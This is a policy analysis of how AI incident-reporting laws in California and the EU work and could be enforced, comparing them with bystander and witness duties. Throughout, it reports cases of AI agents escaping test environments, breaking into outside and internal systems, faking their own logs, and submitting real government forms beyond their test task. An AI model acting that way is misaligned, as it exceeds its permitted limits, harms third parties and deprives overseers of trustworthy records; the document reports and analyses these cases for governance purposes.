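OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack and the intrusion into the Australian health database would probably both qualify. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems would not, since no third party was involved, and neither would the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The definition would therefore require reports of many attacks that outsiders might notice anyway, but leave out some internal failures that only the developer can see.

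OpenAI may have had several motives for asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the same requirements could hold back competitors with less money. A rule that applied to everyone would at least stop OpenAI's rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less on security, which is a respectable reason to want a law, even if it is also self-interested.

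No amendment to the reporting duty appears to have become law by early December 2026, and no one is known to have been penalized under any part of SB 53. The governor's office may be right that legislators expected to update the act, but they gave state agencies little power to update it. The Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that accept federal reporting requirements in place of the state's. Neither agency can change what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to broaden that definition.

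## The EU duty to report serious AI incidents

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to them, but OpenAI did report it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents, covers more kinds of harm than California's law and has far larger fines. However, the act may not cover attacks by models that a company is still testing.

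### Two articles for two kinds of provider

The AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

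Both articles bind providers, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market. The act covers providers wherever they are based, including in the United States, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident that the system caused or is reasonably likely to have caused |
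| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident (10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure) |
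| Start date | 2 August 2025 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities are national regulators that check products on sale.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* (2024) was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules that classify systems as high-risk appear to be among those postponed, and until they apply, Article 73 binds almost no one. A lawyer could still argue that Article 73 already formally applies, because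 it is in a different chapter from most of the postponed rules.

For now, Article 55 is the duty that matters for frontier developers. It was one of the first of its kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

### The definition of a serious incident

The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists:

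- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, but under the EU definition, serious damage to another company's computers could be enough.

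The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that people also help to cause. If hospital software misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result, the software has indirectly harmed the patient. A killing that a chatbot encouraged might count for the same reason, but probably not if the killer had only told the chatbot about it, because the chatbot would not have led to the death. The AI Act therefore does little to make companies report dangerous users like Jesse Van Rootselaar.

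Article 73 requires providers to report once there is a reasonable likelihood that their system caused the harm, even without proof. A provider that needs more time to find out what happened can send an incomplete report and add to it later. California's deception category requires much more certainty.

DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains how to apply the definition under Article 73 but does not cover reports under Article 55. Developers of the most capable models, who report under Article 55, therefore had less official help with the definition than providers under Article 73, whose duty had not yet begun.

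### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay", which could mean two days or two months. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
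| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must send an update on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, whereas California accepts a date and a short summary.

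Signing the code is voluntary and does not change who has to report. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. Only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day has therefore not automatically broken the act, but it will find it harder to argue that it reported without undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

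The code's five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which the act's definition does not include. Because the code is voluntary, it cannot add to the four outcomes in that definition. A company could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also leads to one of those outcomes, such as serious harm to property.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was probably reportable

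In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The act's text supports both conclusions. The table applies the act's reporting conditions to the attack and to similar incidents that might not have to be reported.

| Condition | Hugging Face attack | Similar incident that might escape |
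|---|---|---|
| The act covers the model | One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already on the market | Only an unreleased model takes part |
| An AI system has an incident or malfunction | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company | Same |
| A serious outcome follows | The agents took over servers and copied private code | The agents get in but damage and take nothing |
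| The system caused the outcome | The agents carried out the attack themselves | Same |

The attack did not kill or injure anyone, and Hugging Face stopped it before it could permanently disrupt anything. The listed outcome most likely to apply is therefore serious harm to property. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Most people would call that serious, but a company's lawyers could argue that Hugging Face still has the code and that the servers can be repaired. If the agents also reached personal data, the attack may have involved a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU.

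It is less clear whether the act covers the models. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies to models on the market, while OpenAI says that an unreleased research model mainly drove the attack. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the act's scope.

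Article 55 may still apply before a model is released. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, says providers should report serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model (EU AI Act). This suggests that legislators did not want to exclude everything that happens before release, although a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a company develops from one large training run as the same model, before and after release. If OpenAI built its research model from the same run as a model on sale, Article 55 may cover both. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it did.

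These arguments matter less for this attack because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, helped cause the harm. But the next attack may involve only unreleased models. Developers normally test their most capable models before selling them, so the exemption could exclude the period when new kinds of failure are most likely to appear.

The reporting duty might also not cover an attack on the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, but a company could argue that harm to its own property concerns no one else.

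### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI had notified the AI Office by early September 2026, when *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed the notice. Neither the notice's exact date nor its contents appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline.

They also cannot be sure when the five days began, just as the start of California's 15 days is unclear. There were signs in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI could reasonably argue that these warnings concerned the escape rather than the attack on Hugging Face.

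OpenAI did not file a report about at least two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One was the hijacking of the German website, which agents had used as a message board. The other involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

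Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, but acknowledges that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the company probably had nothing to report. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the AI Office could review it only because outsiders had found the incident. Reporting the Hugging Face attack was a much easier decision, since the victim had already detected it and it was bound to become public.

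### The Commission's first questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began and 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In early September it warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

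In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The requests covered every breach of containment by a model, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission had announced no fine or finding of a violation by early December 2026.

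Asking for every breach avoids the problem of the vague definition. A company might decide that an escape was not a serious incident and not report it, but it cannot leave the escape out of its answer for that reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can also be fined just for answering incompletely or misleadingly. Australia's regulator used a similar power against X. The AI Office must still know enough to ask. Public reports of several attacks had given it good reason to, but it might have no reason if a company's first escape stayed secret.

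### Fines that could outweigh the cost of reporting

The maximum fine for breaking Article 55 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, gives the same limits for Article 73. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for negligence alone, so it does not have to prove that managers deliberately hid an incident.

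For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. A 1% chance of paying that is an expected penalty of €6 million. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the company $5 million on average, so a fine on this scale could make reporting the cheaper choice. But this calculation overstates the deterrent, because regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a first failure to report would probably cost much less.

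The Commission can also demand access to a model, require the company to reduce the model's risks and, in serious cases, have it restricted or withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal is the closest European equivalent to the suspension of Cruise's permits.

### One regulator with a small staff

The AI Office regulates all general-purpose models, so it can compare reports from different companies and notice when the same fault appears twice. This would be harder if the reports went to different national authorities. The office also runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, which an employee can use if they disagree with a decision not to report an incident.

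The unit that uses these powers had only 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission sent its August requests to almost as many companies. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the unit and contributed questions to the requests about escaped models, but a team can take weeks to read the logs of a large test.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the act does not require anyone outside the company to investigate a serious incident. The Commission may examine a model itself or appoint experts to do it, but it can also file the report and do nothing more. METR and Redwood Research discovered the faked logs in a voluntary investigation of limited scope, and another developer could refuse to let them in.

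GovAI also criticises the EU for not requiring developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The act protects trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, and the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Both should make companies more willing to report, although neither prevents the Commission from fining a company over what its report reveals. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to share the lessons either, but the office could do so without breaching confidentiality. For example, if agents escaped through a common flaw in test environments, it could warn other developers about the flaw without naming the company that found it.

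## Why witness laws go unenforced, and which reasons apply to AI developers

The EU's AI Office knows which companies to question, but a prosecutor in Vermont has no list of people who walked past an accident. How much this helps the AI Office depends on why witness laws go unenforced. The table compares the parts of seven duties to aid or notify.

| | Vermont | Massachusetts | Germany (section 323c) | US online services | US crash order | California (SB 53) | EU (Article 55) |
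|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People bound | Anyone | Anyone at the scene | Anyone | Companies that carry or store users' data | Named carmakers, suppliers and operators | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable models |
| Trigger | Grave physical danger | One of five crimes | Accident, emergency or public danger | Apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or enticement | Listed crashes with the system engaged | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incident |
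| Knowledge standard | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge | Suspecting the danger and accepting it | Actual knowledge | Notice from any source | Discovery | Awareness, under the voluntary code |
| Recipient | Anyone who can help | Police | Anyone who can help | NCMEC | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | While the danger lasts | As soon as reasonably practicable | While help is necessary | As soon as reasonably possible | 5 days for serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |
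| Main excuses | Danger, other duties, others helping | Danger | Considerable danger, other duties | None, but no duty to search | None for missing facts | Use of an approved federal rule instead | Possible exemption for testing before release |
| Maximum penalty | $100 | $2,500 | 1 year in prison | $1 million per failure | $139 million per related series | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
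| Known penalties | None | None | 67 convictions in 2021 | None | $1.5 million from Cruise | None | None |

California's law and Article 55 are too new to judge. Among the other five, only the German duty and the crash order have led to known penalties, and those two also have the lowest knowledge standards. The size of the penalty predicts enforcement less well, since online services risk a $1 million fine for failing to report CSAM, yet none is known to have been fined. Five laws are too few to be sure, but they suggest that difficulty in proving knowledge hinders enforcement more than small fines do.

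Melkevik writes in *Against Samaritan Laws* that duties to rescue normally go unenforced in Europe too. Most failures to help may go unpunished, but 67 convictions in a year show that courts can enforce such a duty.

### Obstacles that shrink when the witness is a company

Bystanders rarely know the law. For *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (2001), Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith surveyed 203 employees of state universities in Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota. One question described a man who finds an unconscious mugging victim, has a telephone nearby and walks on. Only Wisconsin has a duty to assist, yet 36% of its respondents expected their state to punish him, compared with 39% in the other three states. The survey also asked about failing to report a known felon, which is a crime in South Dakota. In that state, 80% of respondents expected punishment, compared with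 76% elsewhere. People seemed to assume that the law matched their own moral views.

The Wisconsin question was flawed because the state's duty applies only while a crime is under way, and this mugging was already over. Few respondents probably knew enough to make that distinction.

A frontier developer that fails to report an incident is unlikely to be ignorant of the law. OpenAI, for example, lobbied against SB 53 before it passed and has since proposed amendments to it. The engineers who first notice an escaped agent may know no more about the law than the people in the survey, but their employer can train them.

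Prosecutors may also decline to charge bystanders whose testimony they need, as in the case of the Vermont father who kicked his son. When a developer fails to report an incident involving its own model, there is usually nobody else to convict, so prosecutors lose little by charging the developer. If the offender is a user, the police may need the developer's evidence, but they can get its records with a warrant, which they can't do with a bystander's memory.

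Investigators do still depend partly on a developer's goodwill to understand what happened, as California's complaints about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggest.

It should also be easier to prove what an AI developer knew. A prosecutor who charges a bystander has to show what one person understood in a few frightening minutes. A debate among a dozen employees, like the one at OpenAI about Jesse Van Rootselaar, normally leaves messages. Records can be unreliable, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs, but few bystanders leave any records.

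Companies present a different problem, because what they know is spread among their staff. One engineer may know that an agent got onto the internet, and another may know that an outside company has complained, but neither may connect the two. In 1987 a US federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. It accepted that the jury could treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. Some later courts have been more cautious about combining employees' knowledge this way. SB 53 does not specify whose discovery counts as the developer's.

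### Obstacles that remain

Few failures to help can be proved, as Hyman's count of rescues suggests, and even good proof may not lead to a charge. *Am I My Brother's Keeper* (Yamen, Carr and Bartholomew, 2019) describes what happened after the Florida teenagers filmed Jamel Dunn drowning. They told no official, and his body stayed in the pond for five days. The police recommended charging them under a Florida law that requires people to tell a medical examiner about certain deaths. The maximum fine was $1,000. Prosecutors had the video but declined in June 2018, saying that Florida law "does not address this behavior".

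Frontier developers probably have more incidents to report than Vermont has cases where it could prove that someone failed to help. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. But a regulator can punish a developer for not reporting an incident only if it learns that the incident happened, and when an agent takes over its own developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to complain.

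The developer also has a lot of influence over whether the duty applies. A witness can usually recognise an armed robbery without expert advice, but whether an AI incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" depends on tests that the developer designed and ran. SB 53 has no exceptions for personal danger or family ties, which weaken witness laws the most, but its narrow definitions can allow just as many incidents to go unreported.

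Small penalties also remain a problem. Melkevik objects that duties to rescue let some people pay a fine instead of helping. The objection applies more strongly to SB 53 than to Vermont's law. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, equals about 11 days of the same company's revenue.

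A $1 million case against a famous company is still much more attractive to a prosecutor than a $100 case against a passer-by. So the size of the fine explains officials' inaction less well than it explains developers' silence. However, when California sued OpenAI, it relied mainly on other laws.

Nobody has the job of looking for witnesses who fail to report crimes. Around 2007, Alaska considered a bill to make it a misdemeanor to witness a violent crime and not report it. Officials told the legislature that they expected no significant cost to the state's Department of Law. If they had expected regular prosecutions, they would probably have asked for more money.

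AI developers do have regulators, although the California office that receives their reports cannot sue and the European AI Office has few staff. A specialised agency can penalise a company without having to persuade a busy local prosecutor that the case matters, as NHTSA did with Cruise.

### The driver who has to stop

A developer is more like a driver who has hit another car than like a passer-by. The driver took part in the event, may be to blame for it and has a strong reason to leave. Every US state requires such drivers to stop and identify themselves. Vermont's convictions of drivers who left the scene show that a duty to report oneself can be enforced, though it helps that the other driver usually complains.

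Such a duty seems to conflict with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The leading case on drivers is the US Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971). A driver named Byers passed another vehicle unsafely and caused an accident. California charged him with that and with failing to stop and give his name and address. The state's highest court held that drivers had to stop, but that prosecutors could not use what the law made drivers disclose. It also held that punishing Byers for not stopping would be unfair, because he could not have known about this protection.

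The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four, ruling that the duty was valid without the protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for four justices, reasoned that the law was meant to settle claims for damage, not to help convict drivers, and that it could not work unless drivers reported themselves. The law also applied to millions of people doing something lawful. The Court had previously let gamblers and members of a Communist organisation refuse to register with the government because those duties targeted small groups already under suspicion. Burger added that giving a name and address does not count as testimony under the Constitution.

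Justice John Harlan supplied the fifth vote for narrower reasons. He accepted that Byers faced a real risk of incriminating himself, but thought the state needed the information and was demanding very little. One of the U.S. Supreme Court's four dissenters called it "absolutely fanciful" to deny that the risk was substantial. The dissenters had a point, since both sides agreed that the illegal passing had caused the accident.

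The decision only partly supports mandatory AI incident reporting. Like driving, training a model is lawful, and most incidents are not crimes. But there are few frontier developers, and a useful incident report contains much more than a name and address. Burger left open whether a driver who had stopped could refuse to say anything further. California did require fuller reports after accidents that injured someone, but a statute restricted how the state could use them.

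These limits would matter if frontier developers were individuals, but companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, a rule that dates back to the Supreme Court's 1906 decision in *Hale v. Henkel*. OpenAI could not refuse to file a report on the grounds that it would incriminate the company. A developer therefore could not use the argument that defeated the prosecution of an Ohio mother for failing to report her daughter's rape.

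Employees keep their own privilege, so an engineer who fears prosecution can refuse to answer questions about what they did. The company cannot avoid answering by giving the questions to that engineer, because the Supreme Court held in 1970 that a company must appoint someone who can answer without incriminating themselves. Under a 1988 decision, employees who hold company records must hand them over even if the contents incriminate them. Prosecutors may not, however, tell a jury which employee did so. A regulator can therefore get a report and the records, but perhaps not a frank account from the person who knows most.

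That person may also have reasons to hide the incident from the company's own lawyers. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the theft from the regulators. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and of misprision of felony. Kaufman told Stanford Law School that misprision requires someone to conceal a known felony, so failing to report one is not enough. The charge would rarely fit an AI incident, because a model that acts alone has not committed a felony. An employee who misled investigators could still be charged, as Cruise was, with giving the government a false record.

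### Can an unenforced duty still change conduct?

Defenders of witness laws can reply that prosecutions are the wrong measure. Many people want to obey the law even if no one will punish them for breaking it, and a statute may persuade others that silence is wrong. There is some evidence that laws can change social norms. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) found this in experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. An earlier version by Lane and Nosenzo, with the same title, reported that it happened "often, but not always". The experiments measured people's views of various actions, not whether they behaved differently.

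The best evidence on behaviour comes from voting. Five Swiss cantons once required citizens to vote or pay a fine, usually of less than a dollar, and four later abolished the duty. *Is there an expressive function of Law* (Funk 2004) compared turnout in national elections from 1951 to 1999 and found that abolishing the duty reduced turnout by six to ten percentage points on average. Introducing postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls, had no significant effect, so the removal of such a small fine is unlikely to explain the drop.

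Funk studied only four changes in the law and found no effect in Zurich. Two of the other cantons introduced postal voting at the same time as they abolished the duty, which makes their results harder to interpret. But evidence from India supports the same conclusion. The state of Karnataka made voting compulsory in 2015 without any penalty, which raised turnout in village elections by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*.

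The Swiss duty differed from a witness law in that officials actually collected the fines. In early years the police went to people's homes for the money, and later the cantons sent a bill or added the fine to people's taxes. Funk chose these cantons partly because their citizens certainly knew about the duty, while people in places that didn't enforce it might have forgotten it. Massachusetts has a much larger fine that it never seems to collect. A small fine that officials always collect may do more to remind people of a duty than a large one they don't.

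The direct evidence on duties to aid is weaker and less encouraging. Darley and colleagues also asked what punishment people personally thought the man who walked past the mugging victim deserved. On a 13-point scale, the average answer was 3.6 in Wisconsin and 3.3 elsewhere, which could easily be a chance difference. The survey had an estimated 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a small one. Only 29% of the people contacted took part, and the survey did not measure whether anyone helped. Hyman did count rescues and found no sign that state laws had changed their number.

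*Is there a doctor in the house*, a study from the UNC School of Medicine, did find that doctors who knew more about Good Samaritan laws were more likely to help in an emergency. But those laws protect people who help rather than punish those who don't. Doctors who often help may also have more reason to learn about the laws.

An unenforced duty should influence a company more if the company knows about it. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose twelvefold after Congress made them compulsory, although no platform is known to have been fined. A company may also be more likely to comply if it expects other companies to. In experiments by Tyran and Feld, people obeyed a rule with mild penalties if they had accepted it in a vote, largely because the vote led them to expect that others would cooperate. Developers will find it hard to form that expectation in California, because its confidentiality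 rules prevent them from seeing whether their rivals are reporting.

A report on a developer's own model can lead to lawsuits that cost millions, whereas voting takes an hour and a trafficking report concerns someone else's crime. A sense of duty may therefore lead developers to file only the reports that do them little harm. OpenAI's record in Europe fits this pattern. The company reported the already public attack on Hugging Face but not the hijacking of the German website, though it may have believed it had no duty to report the second incident.

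## How a reporting duty for AI developers could be made enforceable

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had submitted visa applications on the State Department's website. During a test, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

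Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report this. Nobody was hurt and the forms posed no obvious catastrophic risk, so California's law almost certainly did not apply. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no US federal law clearly requires such reports either. Anthropic disclosed the episode anyway, along with cases in which its models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed a fee to access data. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described the harm as minimal. It had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

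Companies that report voluntarily decide when and how to do it. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had broken into a health statistics portal, and then sent an email to a public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. A law can set a deadline and name who must be told, but only for the incidents it covers.

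### Which events should count

In California, developers mostly have to report only after an injury. Arnold and Llerena would require them to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one even if no harm followed. They also suggest requiring reports of anything unexpected, any sign of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and any failure of a developer's safety measures.

Regulators could learn most from events that developers did not expect. But under a duty to report unexpected events, each developer would decide for itself what was unexpected, and SB 53 already depends too much on that kind of judgement. A duty to report plainly observable events listed in the law would be easier to enforce. For example, a court can establish whether an AI agent logged into another company's server without deciding what that implies about the risk of catastrophe.

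Three US agencies came close to such a definition in October. In voluntary guidance, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the government's main cybersecurity agency defined "control incidents" as events in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to Hoefer, an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition seems to fit both the visa applications and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would leave out the takeover. Lawyers would argue over the word "significant", but a regulator could settle many of those arguments by publishing examples.

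GovAI would go further and require reports of near misses, and it would explicitly include incidents during training, testing and internal use. The main argument for counting near misses is that there are many more of them to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine US industries by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, gives figures showing that about 82% of safety events in hospitals injure nobody and fewer than 1% cause serious injury. It also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. The two sets of figures must measure different things, since the hospital data imply only four or five harmless events for each harmful one. The number of near misses depends on how close to harm an event must come before it counts.

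The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments, and warns that broad reporting duties would bury the useful reports. The forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it is arguing for a narrower duty on its own members. The brief also predates the attack on Hugging Face by two months. Even so, NCMEC's experience with reports of child sexual abuse material shows that the concern about excessive reporting is reasonable.

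The federal order on self-driving cars puts most minor crashes into a monthly report. As a compromise, an AI law could divide incidents in a similar way.

| Event | Form of report |
|---|---|
| A model causes a death or serious injury | Individual report within days |
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights | Individual report within days |
| An agent gets into an outside system without permission | Individual report within days |
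| An agent takes over the developer's own critical systems or disables its monitoring | Individual report within days |
| An agent leaves its test environment but reaches nothing important | Short entry in a monthly list |
| A model tries to get out and the developer's controls stop it | Monthly total, with examples |

Even a small office could read a list of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI described to California.

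Any list will miss something, just as California's witness law missed the 16-year-old victim in Richmond. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency limited power to revise the definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early can lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Letting an agency revise the definitions reduces both risks.

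Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, works for the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with few experts, but an agency with power over the definitions should have rules about staff who leave to join developers.

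### What a developer should have known

SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. A stricter law would start it when the developer discovers the incident or would have discovered it with reasonable monitoring.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to say what reasonable monitoring would have found. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and identified three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But it did not discover the visa applications until late September, more than four months after the first one.

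A law that fined developers for every incident they had missed would most heavily penalize those that went back and looked for missed incidents. Regulators should instead judge how well developers monitor their agents. They could require developers to record everything an agent does on a network, search those records within a month and report any long breakdown in monitoring. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. Online services already have a similar reason not to scan for child sexual abuse material.

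Records matter as much as searches, because Anthropic could find a seven-month-old incident only because it had kept the transcripts. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and the October guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs, so developers need to store at least one copy of the logs where their agents can't change it.

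Requiring developers to keep every customer's conversations for years would put privacy at risk, because a thief or a curious employee could do a lot of damage with them. The duty could cover only tests and the developer's internal use of its models, where most of the recent escapes happened.

A statute should also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. The simplest rule would start it when any employee or contractor has evidence of a listed event, or when an outsider tells the company about one. Developers would object that a junior engineer may not recognise an incident, but they can reduce that risk by training their engineers.

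### A short notice, then a full report

An Anthropic model sent the false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months, according to Hoefer. A 15-day deadline starting at discovery would hardly have helped, because almost all of the delay came before the company noticed. Shorter deadlines therefore need to be combined with a duty to monitor.

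The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause of an incident, arguing that they produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on companies. This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation within days, but a weak one against requiring a notice. After the Australian break-in, OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

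Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first, and the details later, where a fuller report would hinder containment of the incident. The notice could be due within 72 hours and state what happened, when, which systems the agent reached and whether it is still active. The full report might follow within 60 days and should answer the questions outsiders asked about the Hugging Face attack, such as what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the agents differed from the public versions and how the company planned to resume testing safely.

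The company should also notify anyone the incident affected, through a contact who can act on the information. A regulator may take weeks to pass on a warning, while the victim may need to change its passwords that day.

### Who investigates

A report is of little use if nobody can check it. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to find the causes of significant AI incidents. It pointed to the boards that investigate transport accidents, whose findings lead to safety rules. GovAI also wants independent investigations, including into near misses that are serious enough. It would require developers to plan how to fix each failure, and would have someone check that they did.

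The Frontier Model Forum is right that requiring reports does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them. The EU's unit of 36 people would struggle to investigate several large incidents at once. Governments could hire outside specialists for each case and bill the developers, instead of keeping a large permanent staff. The investigators would need a legal right to see the logs, since a company with something to hide would be the least likely to share them voluntarily.

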